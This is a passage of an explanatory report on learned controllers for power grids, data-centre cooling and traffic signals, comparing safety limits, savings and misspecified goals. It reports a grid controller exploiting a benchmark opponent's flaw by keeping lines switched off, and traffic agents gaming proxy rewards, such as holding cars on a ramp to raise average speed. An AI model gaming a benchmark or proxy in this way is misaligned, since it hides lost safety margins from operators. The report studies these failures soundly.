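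The Amsterdam team also found that saving money can use up generators' room to reduce their output, and that line loading does not show this loss. When the grid is calm, the controller moves generators back towards their cheapest settings and restores curtailed wind and solar power. This can leave conventional generators at their minimum output, unable to make room for more wind or to relieve a line. In seven of 764 local test weeks, the simulation ended because the generators could not carry out the redispatch within their limits. At the end of those weeks, they could reduce their output by a median of 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in completed weeks. Peak line loading was not lower in the weeks that failed this way.

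The team added a rule that preserves room to reduce output. The controller completed 706 of the 764 weeks with the rule and 697 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Switching off lines to prevent attacks

Another feature of the Amsterdam entry had a clearer effect, and it depends on how the simulated opponent works. The opponent can disconnect 22 of the 186 lines, which lie in three regions. Each region has its own hidden schedule, in which attacks come about 32 hours apart and last two hours on average. For each attack, the opponent selects one of the region's attackable lines, and it is four times as likely to select the most heavily loaded line as the least loaded one.

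However, the opponent cancels the attack if any attackable line in the region is already out of service. It also does not reset its timer, so it uses up another scheduled attack at each later step until none are left. Each region has only about five scheduled attacks a week, so a single disconnected line can soon make the region safe from attack for the rest of the week.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues built their controller to take advantage of this. In each region, it switches off the attackable line that the rest of the network can most easily do without in simulations of many grid states. It does this whenever every line in the grid is at or below 95 per cent of its limit, and keeps the lines off until some line exceeds 100 per cent. Unlike the controller's other main actions, switching these lines off does not require a simulation to check that the grid can cope.

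The team ran the same 764 weeks with and without this feature:

| | Lines switched off on purpose | Feature disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks carried out | 62 | 2,378 |
| Weeks completed | 706 | 679 |

The net gain of 27 weeks comes from 60 weeks that the controller completed only with the feature and 33 that it completed only without it. If the feature made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. Some of the 33 losses may have occurred because the controller ran the grid with fewer lines, though any change to the controller alters the course of a week and so produces some losses and gains.

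Measured safety rose because the simulated attacks almost disappeared. As Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out, the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. In a real grid, storms, faults and saboteurs can still hit a region when one of its lines is already off.

Switching off a line to keep the opponent away reduces the grid's redundancy. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share a load of 180 megawatts between two towns, so each carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and stay within their limits, so the connection has N-1 security. If the controller switches one line off, the remaining two also carry 90 each, but if one of them then fails, the last line has to carry 180 and trips. The connection still has N-0 security but no longer has N-1 security. A score based on survival is the same whether two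 or three lines are on, as long as no attack comes.

The competition's cost score reflects a small part of this. Losses in a line rise with the square of the current, so two lines carrying 90 megawatts each lose about 50 per cent more than three lines carrying 60. The score counts this wasted energy, but not how likely another failure is or how much harm it would do. The 2019 score, which rewarded spare capacity on every line, would probably have penalised keeping a line out of service more heavily.

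Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker able to choose another target "could instead exploit the redundancy lost by withholding". They also stress that they tested one network under one attack protocol, and that tests on other networks would be needed to show whether the results transfer.

The feature accounts for only a modest share of the controller's success. Without it, the controller still completed 679 weeks, compared with 152 for an agent that did nothing. But even with the feature disabled, the controller did not reconnect a region's only disconnected attackable line unless the grid was overloaded, so it may still have avoided some attacks. The team did not report how many weeks the controller completes with both the feature and this rule disabled.

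The flaw also affects agents that make no attempt to exploit it. An agent that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, 60 fewer than the agent that took no action. It faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the inactive agent, because each repair exposed a region to attack again. Operators should normally reconnect a line after a fault, but in this benchmark doing so led to more blackouts. The Amsterdam team found the rule by studying the opponent and disclosed how they used it. An agent trained by trial and error could learn to leave lines disconnected because it survived longer that way, and its designers might mistake the habit for skill.

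A direct test would run the same controller against an opponent that picks another line when one is already out. Krame Kadurha and colleagues go further, proposing attackers that adapt their timing and targets to cause the most interruption or cost. The organisers could also report, at each step of the week, the worst line loading after the loss of any further line. This would show how much N-1 margin the controller loses by switching off lines, even in weeks without an attack.

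## Saving energy in data-centre cooling under temperature limits

The learned grid controllers described so far ran in simulation, but AI controllers have run the cooling equipment of working data centres since at least 2018. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. To remove it, refrigeration machines called chillers cool water, pumps send the water to air-cooling units in the server rooms, and fans in those units blow cold air towards the servers. Cooling uses about 30 to 40 per cent of the electricity in a large data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The usual objective is to use less energy, and the main constraints are temperature limits.

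### Energy and the time left to react

Warmer data centres take less energy to cool. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a white paper by Lin, Zhang and VanGilder from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, cites an estimate that raising the temperature of the chilled water by 1 °C saves about 3.5 per cent of a chiller's power. But a warmer room overheats sooner if the cooling stops. In a power cut, batteries usually keep the servers running until generators start, but the fans, pumps and chillers often have no battery backup. The air can then heat up by 5 °C a minute or more. In one of the white paper's examples, a generator restarts the fans and pumps after one minute, but the chiller needs 12 minutes, and the room stays too hot until about 17 minutes after the power cut.

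Suppose the servers tolerate air at up to 35 °C and the room heats by 5 °C a minute. A room at 20 °C reaches the limit in three minutes and a room at 25 °C in two. If the operator of the warmer room can also run the water 5 °C warmer, the chiller uses roughly 17 per cent less power, but there is one minute less before the room reaches the limit. Some AI servers leave less time. According to Equinix's *Top 3 Myths about Data Center Operating Temperatures* (2025), NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200 operate at up to 30 °C, which the cooler room would reach in two minutes and the warmer room in one.

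In densely packed rooms, colder supply air adds very little time before servers overheat if cooling fails. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* (2014) summarises a study by the server maker Dell. Lowering the supply air from 25 to 18 °C added about 45 seconds before the air entering the servers reached 35 °C at about 1.6 kilowatts per square metre, but only five seconds at 3.8 kilowatts per square metre. At the higher density, running the fans on battery power extended the time from ten seconds to five minutes. An operator of such a room can reasonably choose warmer air and use part of the savings to pay for batteries.

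Running fewer chillers leaves less spare cooling capacity, which temperature readings do not show. If a single chiller carries the whole load and fails, the room has no active cooling until another one starts. Lin and colleagues also point out that a plant whose capacity exactly matches the heat load cannot bring an overheated room back down. Running more equipment can sometimes save energy, however. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that Google's operators learned from an AI system's recommendations to spread the cooling load over more machines.

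### Google's limits and fallbacks

That system, which Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2016, only gave recommendations. Operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller then selects the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy the safety limits.

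The operators write the controller's limits. The controller discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks its chosen action against these limits. The data centre's local control system then checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the system leaves it automatically after breaking a limit. The ordinary rule-based controls then take over smoothly.

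Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level when autonomous control began and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. Because the baseline is historical, the saving includes the effect of any other improvements made since. Gamble and Gao do not report temperature measurements or the number of violations or returns to ordinary control.

The controller saved some energy without running the data centre warmer. In winter, it learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Google deliberately confined it to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability, and planned to widen that range later.

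### Putting a building's limits into formulas

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested a controller called BCOOLER on a university's chiller plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues say BCOOLER's core learning algorithm is similar to the one Google used in its data centres.

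BCOOLER's reward depends only on energy use. The safety requirements are 59 limits on its actions, such as a chiller's maximum temperature setting, and 24 limits on sensor readings. The team chose limits over penalties partly because it found it very hard to elicit penalty values.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action limits. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination and the most extreme value each limited sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, BCOOLER adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and discards the combination if the sum exceeds the limit. For example, if water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 7.0 °C, a combination passes with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C but fails with 0.3 °C. This safety margin shrinks as the predictions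 get closer together, but they may be close together and still wrong for conditions missing from the training data.

Trane's ordinary rule-based controller, the Sequence of Operations, took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. DeepMind and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. In each case, a person at Trane had to turn AI control back on.

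Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the ordinary controller took, and the team worked with Trane to relax them. This was sensible if the ordinary controller was safe in those situations. But a controller that searches for energy savings may stay in a risky state that a rule-based controller passes through only occasionally.

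To protect the chillers, the controller could not switch them on or off more than once every two hours. Stopping one safely therefore required predicting whether the others would suffice for that long, which meant looking much further ahead than 15 minutes. The team left this decision to fixed rules based on expert knowledge and past data, so the choice that most directly affects reserve capacity was not learned. Running fewer chillers did not always save energy, since two used more power than one at a heat load of about 700 kilowatts but less at about 2,800 kilowatts.

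The team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the ordinary controller for three months at each site. It discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. This is a stronger comparison than Google's. The team had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to improve on.

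The safety results are less precise. Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER satisfied the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. Such averages do not show how long or severe the worst violations were.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. A thermometer inside a chiller read about 1.1 °C higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. BCOOLER set the chiller to 8.3 °C, and the water in the main pipe reached the limit without exceeding it. The team presents this as an efficiency gain, but it used up the accidental 1.1 °C reserve that the calibration error had provided. If the thermometer in the main pipe had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have pushed the real temperature above the limit.

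### Meta's airflow and water savings

Meta is the only one of these operators to report saving water as well as energy. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that has set the airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. The data centres there cool servers with outside air and evaporate water into it when the weather is hot or dry. Compared with the original control system, the controller cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average over a couple of years.

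Reducing airflow saves both energy and water, because the fans use less power and, in hot and dry weather, the cooling system uses less water. But too little airflow can raise temperatures by letting hot exhaust air return to the cold aisles, the corridors from which servers draw their air. Meta trains the controller in a physics-based simulator, partly so that training can cover conditions that have not yet occurred in the data centres.

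Meta writes that temperatures "never went out of spec" but does not say how many hours it measured or how close the hottest aisles came to the limit. In 2024, it was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

### Two server rooms in China

Zhan and colleagues provide the most detailed temperature record. In 2024 they ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours in two rooms of a commercial data centre that hosts a video-sharing website. It replaced PID controllers, simple feedback devices that each adjust one air-cooling unit according to nearby temperatures. The operator first let the researchers control four units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven.

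The air-cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy relative to the servers' consumption, and no cold aisle exceeded the 25 °C limit. In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler than under PID control. The controller ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves a little wider. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10 per cent cuts its power by about 27 per cent.

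The largest savings, 20 and 21 per cent, come from the runs with every unit under AI control. These runs took place in October and November, lasted 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other, and were compared with 14 hours of PID control in May. In a longer test, AI controlled four units for two weeks, followed by two weeks of PID control. Energy use was lower under AI control at every level of server load.

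The percentages also cover only part of the cooling. In the second room, the air-cooling units' consumption fell from 6.0 to 4.9 per cent of the servers' consumption, so the saving was little more than 1 per cent of what the servers used. Opening the valves wider may also shift work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found that the water temperature and pump speed stayed stable after the AI took over, but their savings figure does not include the chillers' electricity.

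Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show how much such boundaries can affect the estimated saving. In their simulated building, advanced control appeared to save $1.83 on heating one zone, but the neighbouring zone then cost $1.21 more to heat, so the net saving was $0.62. Zhan and colleagues avoid this error within the server room by counting all its air-cooling units, including those still under PID control.

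Unlike BCOOLER, this controller has its temperature limit in the reward. Each cold-aisle sensor contributes a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)),

where T is its temperature in degrees Celsius. This comes to 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 and 2.13 at 27. Because the penalty starts to grow below the limit, the controller has some incentive to keep a margin, though energy savings can still outweigh it. On a small test installation with 22 servers, multiplying the weight of this penalty by five or ten had little effect on energy use, and temperatures stayed within the limit at every setting. Those tests lasted six hours each. Two other learning methods broke a 22 °C limit on the same installation.

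Another design choice could matter more in an emergency. To avoid abrupt changes, the software averages the controller's latest command with the previous four. If the controller raised a fan's speed from 40 to 100 per cent, the first command sent would be 52 per cent, and the fan would reach full speed only 20 minutes later, since commands come every five minutes. This delay suits the slow changes of normal operation, but it would be far too long after a failure that heats the room by several degrees a minute, unless another control intervened.

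| Deployment | Baseline | Duration | Saving | Temperature violations | Measure of lost margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Historical performance | Nine months | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling | No figures | None |
| Two commercial sites (Luo and colleagues) | Ordinary controller on alternate days | Three months each | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Rate comparable to baseline | None |
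| One data-centre region (Meta) | Original airflow settings | A couple of years | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | None reported, no hours given | None |
| Two server rooms (Zhan and colleagues) | PID control | Over 2,000 hours | 14–21% of air-cooling units' energy | None above 25 °C | Aisle temperatures only |

A newer Japanese trial, due to start in July 2026, may bring better temperature data by predicting the thermal state of the servers and adjusting the cooling to match. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes the plan but contains no results. Measurements inside the servers could reveal danger that room sensors miss. In the cooling-failure experiments of *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis* (2016), internal sensors showed significantly less time before overheating than external ones. A limit on aisle temperature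 therefore does not fully protect the chips, much as Spain's limit on transmission voltage did not protect the plant near Granada.

### What live tests reveal and miss

Live operation exposes problems that a simulator omits unless its designers anticipated them. Luo and colleagues encountered sensors that drifted, stuck or jumped after recalibration, and chillers that lost efficiency as dirt built up and regained it after cleaning. Their early networks predicted energy use well but ignored the controller's actions, because the ordinary controller had rarely varied its settings and the data contained little evidence about the effects of other settings. Ordinary accuracy tests missed this fault. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also notes that researchers have seen controllers perform worse in the field as conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions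 about load inflate simulation results.

Experiments that require temperature violations are better suited to simulation, because no data-centre operator would permit them. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a heated house and treated its temperature range either as a strict limit or as a weighted penalty. At the largest weight tested on all three algorithms, the choice of algorithm changed energy use by at most 2 per cent, while switching to strict limits changed it by 7 to 33 per cent. As the weight rose, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour outside the range grew about a hundredfold.

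A data centre is a different plant, but if avoiding its last few temperature violations also takes a lot of energy, a controller could save a noticeable amount by allowing slightly more of them. In that case, an energy saving is hard to interpret without exact violation figures, and describing violations as "comparable" is not precise enough. Simulated benchmarks already report such figures. For example, *LC-Opt* (2025), which covers liquid-cooled servers, measures both power use and the percentage of time that temperatures stay within bounds.

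A live test without violations does not rule out a considerable risk. If violations happened independently and once every four weeks on average, a 2,000-hour test would still have about a one in twenty chance of recording none. Equipment failures are rarer, and if a serious cooling failure happened once every two years on average, a test of that length would have only about an 11 per cent chance of including one. None of the four deployment reports describes a test in which researchers deliberately stopped a chiller or cut the power while the AI was in control.

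Trials also tend to begin with cautious limits. According to *AI controls support AI demand surge*, an operator's log on the website of the cooling-software company Phaidra, the AI's temperature settings would stay well inside the customer's contract limits for the first few months to build trust. This is good practice, but when the operator later widens the limits to save more energy, the controller works in conditions that the trial's safety record doesn't cover.

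The four reports also don't include a log of incidents. Luo and colleagues mention that BCOOLER's automatic removal from control sometimes revealed faulty data, but not how often it happened. A record of these removals would be useful evidence, because the ordinary controller had to take over each time. That controller has only the equipment and time that remain. If the AI has left the room warm with one chiller running and that chiller fails, another may still need 12 minutes to start after the ordinary controller takes over.

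Operators could measure this margin without causing a failure. The simple model that Lin and colleagues use treats a room's air as uniformly mixed and quickly estimates how it would heat up after a loss of cooling. Operators could run such a model every few minutes, assuming by default that the largest working chiller has failed, to estimate how many minutes the servers would have left under AI control and under the ordinary rules. This would be the cooling equivalent of an N-1 check, and operators could set a minimum number of minutes.

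## Traffic control when a goal is misweighted or left out

A data-centre operator both pays for the cooling and decides how warm the servers may get, but a traffic signal divides time among road users who want different things. Its designer therefore has to rank their interests even when every safety limit is met. The designer can easily give a goal the wrong weight or leave it out, and researchers have studied both mistakes most closely in road traffic.

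### Competing goals at a junction

The usual goals are short delays, high throughput (the number of vehicles that get through), low emissions, fairness between directions and a low risk of collision. *SIGMA* (2026) adds predictable switching and a quick response to emergency vehicles.

Designers usually handle the most obvious danger, vehicles on crossing paths, by limiting what the controller can do. The controller in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) must leave five seconds of clearance between green phases, regardless of its reward. With this limit, longer green phases increase throughput but make some drivers wait longer. Suppose two directions alternate, each with 25 seconds of green and five of clearance. The junction loses 10 seconds of every 60 to clearance, and a driver who just misses the green waits 35 seconds. If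 each green lasts 55 seconds, the junction loses only 10 seconds of every 120, but a driver who just misses the green waits 65 seconds.

Fairness can conflict with collision risk. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, compared versions of PressLight, an existing learned signal controller, in simulation. One version trained on its usual reward. Another trained on an objective with a weight of 2 on fairness, 1 on waiting, 0.5 on queues and nothing on safety. The researchers measured unfairness as the largest gap between approaches in the number of vehicles served. They counted a conflict whenever a car would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds at current speeds, as when a 10-metre gap closes at 8 metres a second. In each cell, the figure for the usual reward comes first:

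| Network | Service gap (vehicles) | Conflicts | Emergency stops | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 junction | 340 → 22 | 259 → 840 | 26 → 6 | 159 → 162 |
| Bullhead City, 1 junction | 525 → 0 | 160 → 210 | 8 → 7 | 129 → 123 |
| Tempe, 16 junctions | 171 → 81 | 6,938 → 5,460 | 152 → 88 | 92 → 85 |
| Bullhead City, 3 junctions | 550 → 0 | 531 → 502 | 9 → 36 | 147 → 134 |

At the single Tempe junction, service became much fairer and travel time barely changed, but conflicts more than tripled. Someone who checked only fairness and travel time would have approved the new controller. Emergency stops, another safety measure, fell at that junction, while on the three-junction network they rose and conflicts fell. Each result comes from one training run, and the two versions of the controller were trained in different simulators, so the fairness goal may not be the only cause of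 these changes.

### Priorities stated in words

A designer can describe the desired balance in a sentence instead of choosing weights. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at one simulated four-way junction. They used a large language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, to judge which of two stretches of traffic better matched the stated priorities.

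The method works in a loop:

1. The signal controller runs the junction, and the software stores what happens.
2. The software picks pairs of short recorded segments and turns each into text listing the signal phase, traffic density and queues, along with results such as vehicles served and carbon emitted.
3. The language model assesses each segment on every goal, compares the two and outputs 1 or 2 for the better one, or 0 if it is unsure. The software discards the zeros.
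4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred segments higher scores.
5. The controller trains on those scores, and the loop repeats with its new behaviour.

The reward model learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(segment 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)/β)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores and β sets how sharply the probability responds. With β = 1, a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of preference, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the language model's actual choices as probable as possible. Zhao and colleagues train three reward models and spend most of the comparisons on pairs about which the three disagree.

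In one experiment, researchers instructed a language-guided controller to reduce environmental impact while "preserving or only marginally reducing throughput". They compared it with controllers trained on throughput alone, on emissions alone, and on a weighted sum of both. For the weighted sum, they tried nine weightings and kept the best, which gave throughput a weight of 0.7. The language-guided controller did better than both single-goal controllers. It roughly matched the weighted-sum controller on throughput, but traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 under the weighted sum.

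That is a respectable result for one instruction against the best of nine settings. The labels were also cheap, since the roughly 20,000 comparisons in each run cost 10 to 20 US cents. However, the reported total of one to two million tokens (word fragments) is only 50 to 100 per comparison, and describing even a single segment seems to take more than that. The true cost may therefore be several times higher, though still small.

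In a second experiment, both directions had equal traffic and only the wording of the instructions changed. When asked for balance, the controller served both directions almost equally. When asked to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses, it gave that direction 58 per cent of throughput. That share rose to 77 per cent when the controller was asked to ensure high north–south throughput because there might be emergency vehicles.

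This result supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that prompts can steer a controller, but the last figure also implies severe neglect of the other direction. Each pair of opposing approaches received 1,400 vehicles an hour. Even if every north–south vehicle got through, a 77 per cent share means that only about 420 of the 1,400 east–west vehicles did. The instruction set no limit on how long east–west drivers could wait.

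### Words compared with weights

Stating a traffic controller's goals in words avoids some of the problems of a weighted sum. The designer does not have to set an exchange rate between vehicles and grams of carbon dioxide, and a city official can read the goals and object to them. Words can also express something close to a limit, for example that throughput may fall only marginally.

Someone still has to decide what "marginally" means. When a designer sets weights, that decision is visible. Here, a language model makes it thousands of times, and the result is built into a reward model that is harder to inspect than a weight. A different language model might interpret the same sentence differently.

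The labels also record only which segment is better, not by how much. A segment with a near-collision and one with a slightly longer queue can therefore receive the same label when each is compared with a better segment. Rare dangers will have little influence on the reward unless they appear in many pairs. On average, the language model was unsure about 44 per cent of the pairs, and the reward model learned nothing from those. If these were the pairs in which goals conflicted most evenly, the reward is least reliable for the trade-offs on which the designer most needed guidance.

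A learned reward can also pick up accidental patterns. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is what people actually want and s is a feature that happened to go with it in the preference data. A system that optimises r hard will seek out situations with a high s. The paper gives an example in which training lowers true acceptability even though the reward looked accurate beforehand.

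Words can also refer to things the controller cannot detect. The junction's controller received the signal phase, densities and queues, but nothing that would identify an ambulance. It therefore could not wait for one to arrive and then clear the road. It could only favour north–south traffic the whole time.

Goals are easier to specify in plain language than as weights, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure conflicts between vehicles, so they provide no evidence that plain language is safer. The protection against crossing traffic came from a two-second yellow light that the software inserted automatically. Neither the language model nor the reward could change it, which seems right. In the nine-weight search, the researchers also saw the traffic that different weights produced before choosing one, a benefit that a single instruction lacks.

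### Proxy rewards and sudden failures

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides some of the clearest evidence about badly chosen goals. Its traffic experiments used self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, not traffic signals. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration low. The researchers trained the cars on proxy rewards, which stand in for the true objective, and then scored them on the true one. They varied the controllers' capability by changing the size of the neural networks.

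| Proxy reward | Type of error | Did true performance fall? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near a merge | Part of the network ignored | Yes | Yes |

A reasonable proxy such as average speed can fail. Cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. Controllers with small networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Controllers with larger networks kept the cars stopped on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to make room.

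Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge and everyone drives at 20 metres a second, the average speed is 20. If the two stop on the ramp instead and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average is 22.5, so the score improves even though two cars never arrive.

The harmless and the harmful behaviour arose under the same reward. A larger network was enough to find the harmful strategy, which scored better. The change was abrupt, so extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it. Finer control over acceleration similarly lowered true performance while leaving the proxy score about the same. An infrastructure operator who upgrades a controller without changing its reward would therefore need to repeat the safety tests.

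The networks that behaved well could be very small. Pan and colleagues used a network with a single layer of four units as the trusted example for the average-speed proxy. They tried to detect bad controllers by comparing each controller's actions with the trusted network's. For this proxy, two of the three detectors scored 53 and 55 per cent at distinguishing good controllers from bad, where guessing gives 50, and the third scored 71.

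Across traffic and three other settings, only five of nine proxies lowered true performance, four of them suddenly. Underweighting acceleration was harmless, perhaps because the best way to shorten commutes did not require much acceleration. The size of a specification error is therefore not a reliable predictor of its consequences.

Al Rafi and colleagues ran into this problem while designing their own fairness measure. A gridlocked junction serves no approach, so the gap between approaches is close to zero. A controller that caused gridlock therefore scored better than a fair one until the team added a penalty for waiting. They caught the fault because traffic researchers recognize gridlock. A flaw that produced plausible traffic would have been harder to notice.

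### Staying near familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same traffic simulator to explain why average speed had looked like a sensible proxy. Under ordinary driving, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But ordinary drivers hardly ever park on a ramp indefinitely, and once a controller keeps a car parked there, this correlation no longer holds.

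Their remedy penalises a controller for departing from a familiar base policy, here a model of human driving. The penalty depends on which situations the controller brings about as well as on its individual actions, because small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. The controller maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how far its mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weaker correlation between proxy and true reward calls for a larger λ.

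The true reward was the negative of total commute time, in thousands, so scores nearer zero are better. The base policy scored −2.28. Training on average speed alone gave −57.38, about 25 times worse than the base policy. Adding the penalty gave −1.15, and training directly on the true reward gave −0.93. The penalised controller therefore achieved more than four fifths of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, while still optimising the flawed proxy.

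This method suits infrastructure, where an established rule-based controller can usually serve as the base policy. The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers report results for whichever of several penalty strengths scored best on the true reward. A designer with only a proxy reward could not make that selection. The method also requires an acceptable base policy.

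*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) goes further by training controllers against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. In five test environments, these controllers had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it can guard against a wrong weight but not against a goal left out of those features.

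Adjusting the visible goals may not make up for a missing one. Al Rafi and colleagues trained signal controllers in a simulator that could not calculate emissions or conflicts, then scored them on objectives that in some cases included those quantities. Two methods searched for better weights on the visible goals, using only a total score from each trial of the deployed controller. Both typically did worse than making no adjustment. A third method, which estimated the hidden weights and kept the original controller as a fallback, improved the typical result.

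### A theorem about omitted goals

These experiments raise the question of whether leaving out a goal must eventually do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that it must under certain assumptions:

- People value several quantities, and more of each is always better.
- The quantities compete for limited resources, so giving up some of one frees room for another.
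- The controller's objective omits at least one quantity, and nobody ever changes that objective.
- The controller pushes its objective as high as it can go.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted quantity can fall low enough to do serious harm.

If the controller settles at an optimum, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the controller could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the optimum. By the main theorem, overall value can also fall below any chosen level if the minimum of an omitted quantity is low enough.

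In a two-goal version of the paper's example, x is throughput and y is a safety margin, neither below zero. The total value is x + y, and the resource limit is x² + y² ≤ 100. The system starts at x = 6 and y = 8, with a total of 14. A controller that maximizes only throughput raises x and lets y shrink. The total first rises to about 14.1, when x and y are both about 7.1, so an early trial would have shown an improvement. It then falls to 10, when x = 10 and y = 0.

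### How real infrastructure differs

Infrastructure has floors that the controller cannot lower, such as minimum green times and clearance intervals. In the example, a hard limit of y ≥ 7 would stop the controller at x = 7.14, with the total still at 14.1. But a floor protects only the quantity it applies to, as with Spain's limit on transmission voltage.

Some goals can improve together, as when smoother traffic reduces both delay and emissions. More is not always better, since grid voltage has an upper limit as well as a lower one. In either case, the theorem's conclusion need not follow, though performance on an omitted goal may still get worse.

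Real controllers also optimise incompletely, because their training and their choice of actions are limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among those that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that one should not rely on accidental limits, since a more capable controller may no longer have them.

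Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse what happens when the objective is not fixed because operators intervene. If people regularly update the objective to include what currently matters most, they can guarantee improvement, provided the controller does not waste resources or change the world too quickly for them to respond. Spain's grid operators did not have time to stop the final rise in voltage, but a traffic engineer may have time to notice a growing queue.

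The operators must also be able to observe the omitted quantity, because if no one measures near-collisions, no one will know when to add them to the objective. In the model, switching the controller off freezes the world in its current state, but traffic at a real junction keeps moving, and whatever takes over must handle the existing queues.

Another remedy in the paper is to forbid the controller from changing anything its objective omits, so that gains on the objective are real gains. This is hard for quantities that nobody has listed, but operators could apply it to those they already monitor.

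### Adding a measured safety goal

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, included safety directly in the reward. They simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs without traffic signals, where self-driving cars decide whether to stop or go and the human drivers behind them follow. The reward favours clearing the car's own queue and penalises uneven queues and entering the junction when other vehicles are about to cross.

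The size of the crossing penalty depends on how many vehicles are near the conflict point on other paths. Three vehicles give a threat score of 3/5 = 0.6, and the weight of 0.5 turns this into a penalty of 0.3 for choosing to go. If the move is actually unsafe, a built-in check blocks it and the car loses a further point. The conflict rate is the percentage of "go" decisions that the check blocks:

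| Share of self-driving cars | Earlier learned controller | New controller | New controller with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.5% | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 23.6% |
| 60% | 22.1% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Delay fell as well, so safety and speed were largely compatible in this network. At a 90 per cent share, the average wait was 3.71 seconds, a third less than with the earlier controller, and at 40 per cent it fell from 6.42 to 5.69 seconds. Islam and Li attribute the shorter waits to the new goals, because preventing conflicts and neglected queues also prevents local gridlock.

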